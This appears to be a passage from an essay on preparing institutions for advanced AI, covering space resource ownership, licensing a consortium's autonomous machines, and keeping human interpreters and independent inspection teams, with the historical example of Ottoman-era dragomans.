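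Their examples include the ownership of resources in space, which is directly relevant to the settlement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but since 2015 American law has let citizens own what they extract. If the consortium's machines occupied the best asteroids before governments had agreed on further rules, the first launch might by itself determine who owns the resources. Companies that already owned mines in space would then oppose any rule that took those mines away.

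An authority can therefore postpone the launch while speeding up the agreement. Delay is useful for steps that close off choices, such as sending machines that need nothing from Earth, but harmful for steps that keep choices open, such as securing a right to inspect the machines while the consortium still needs a licence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superhuman AI soon, but most of these preparations would make sense even to someone who thought it was fifty years away. The exception is a detailed law for beings nobody has met, which could set a bad precedent.

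#### Keeping go-betweens

People would also have to act early to preserve the option of using Roden's interpreters, who could deal with both humans and successors. Interpreters are easy to train while the two groups still live together, but may be impossible to replace later. The ministry could keep enhanced and unenhanced children in the same schools, so that nobody would need a special interpreter for another generation or two. The consortium could keep a staff of engineers who work with the machines every day and understand how the machines choose projects.

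But anyone who depends on a go-between has to trust them. For centuries, European embassies in Constantinople relied on dragomans, local interpreters who did much of the negotiating. An ambassador who spoke no Turkish could not easily tell whose interests his dragoman was serving, and in 1669 France founded a school to train its own interpreters. The licensing authority would be in the same position if only the consortium's engineers understood the machines. It could make readable records a condition of the licence and pay a second team to interpret them independently. It could start both while the machines still need processors from Earth.
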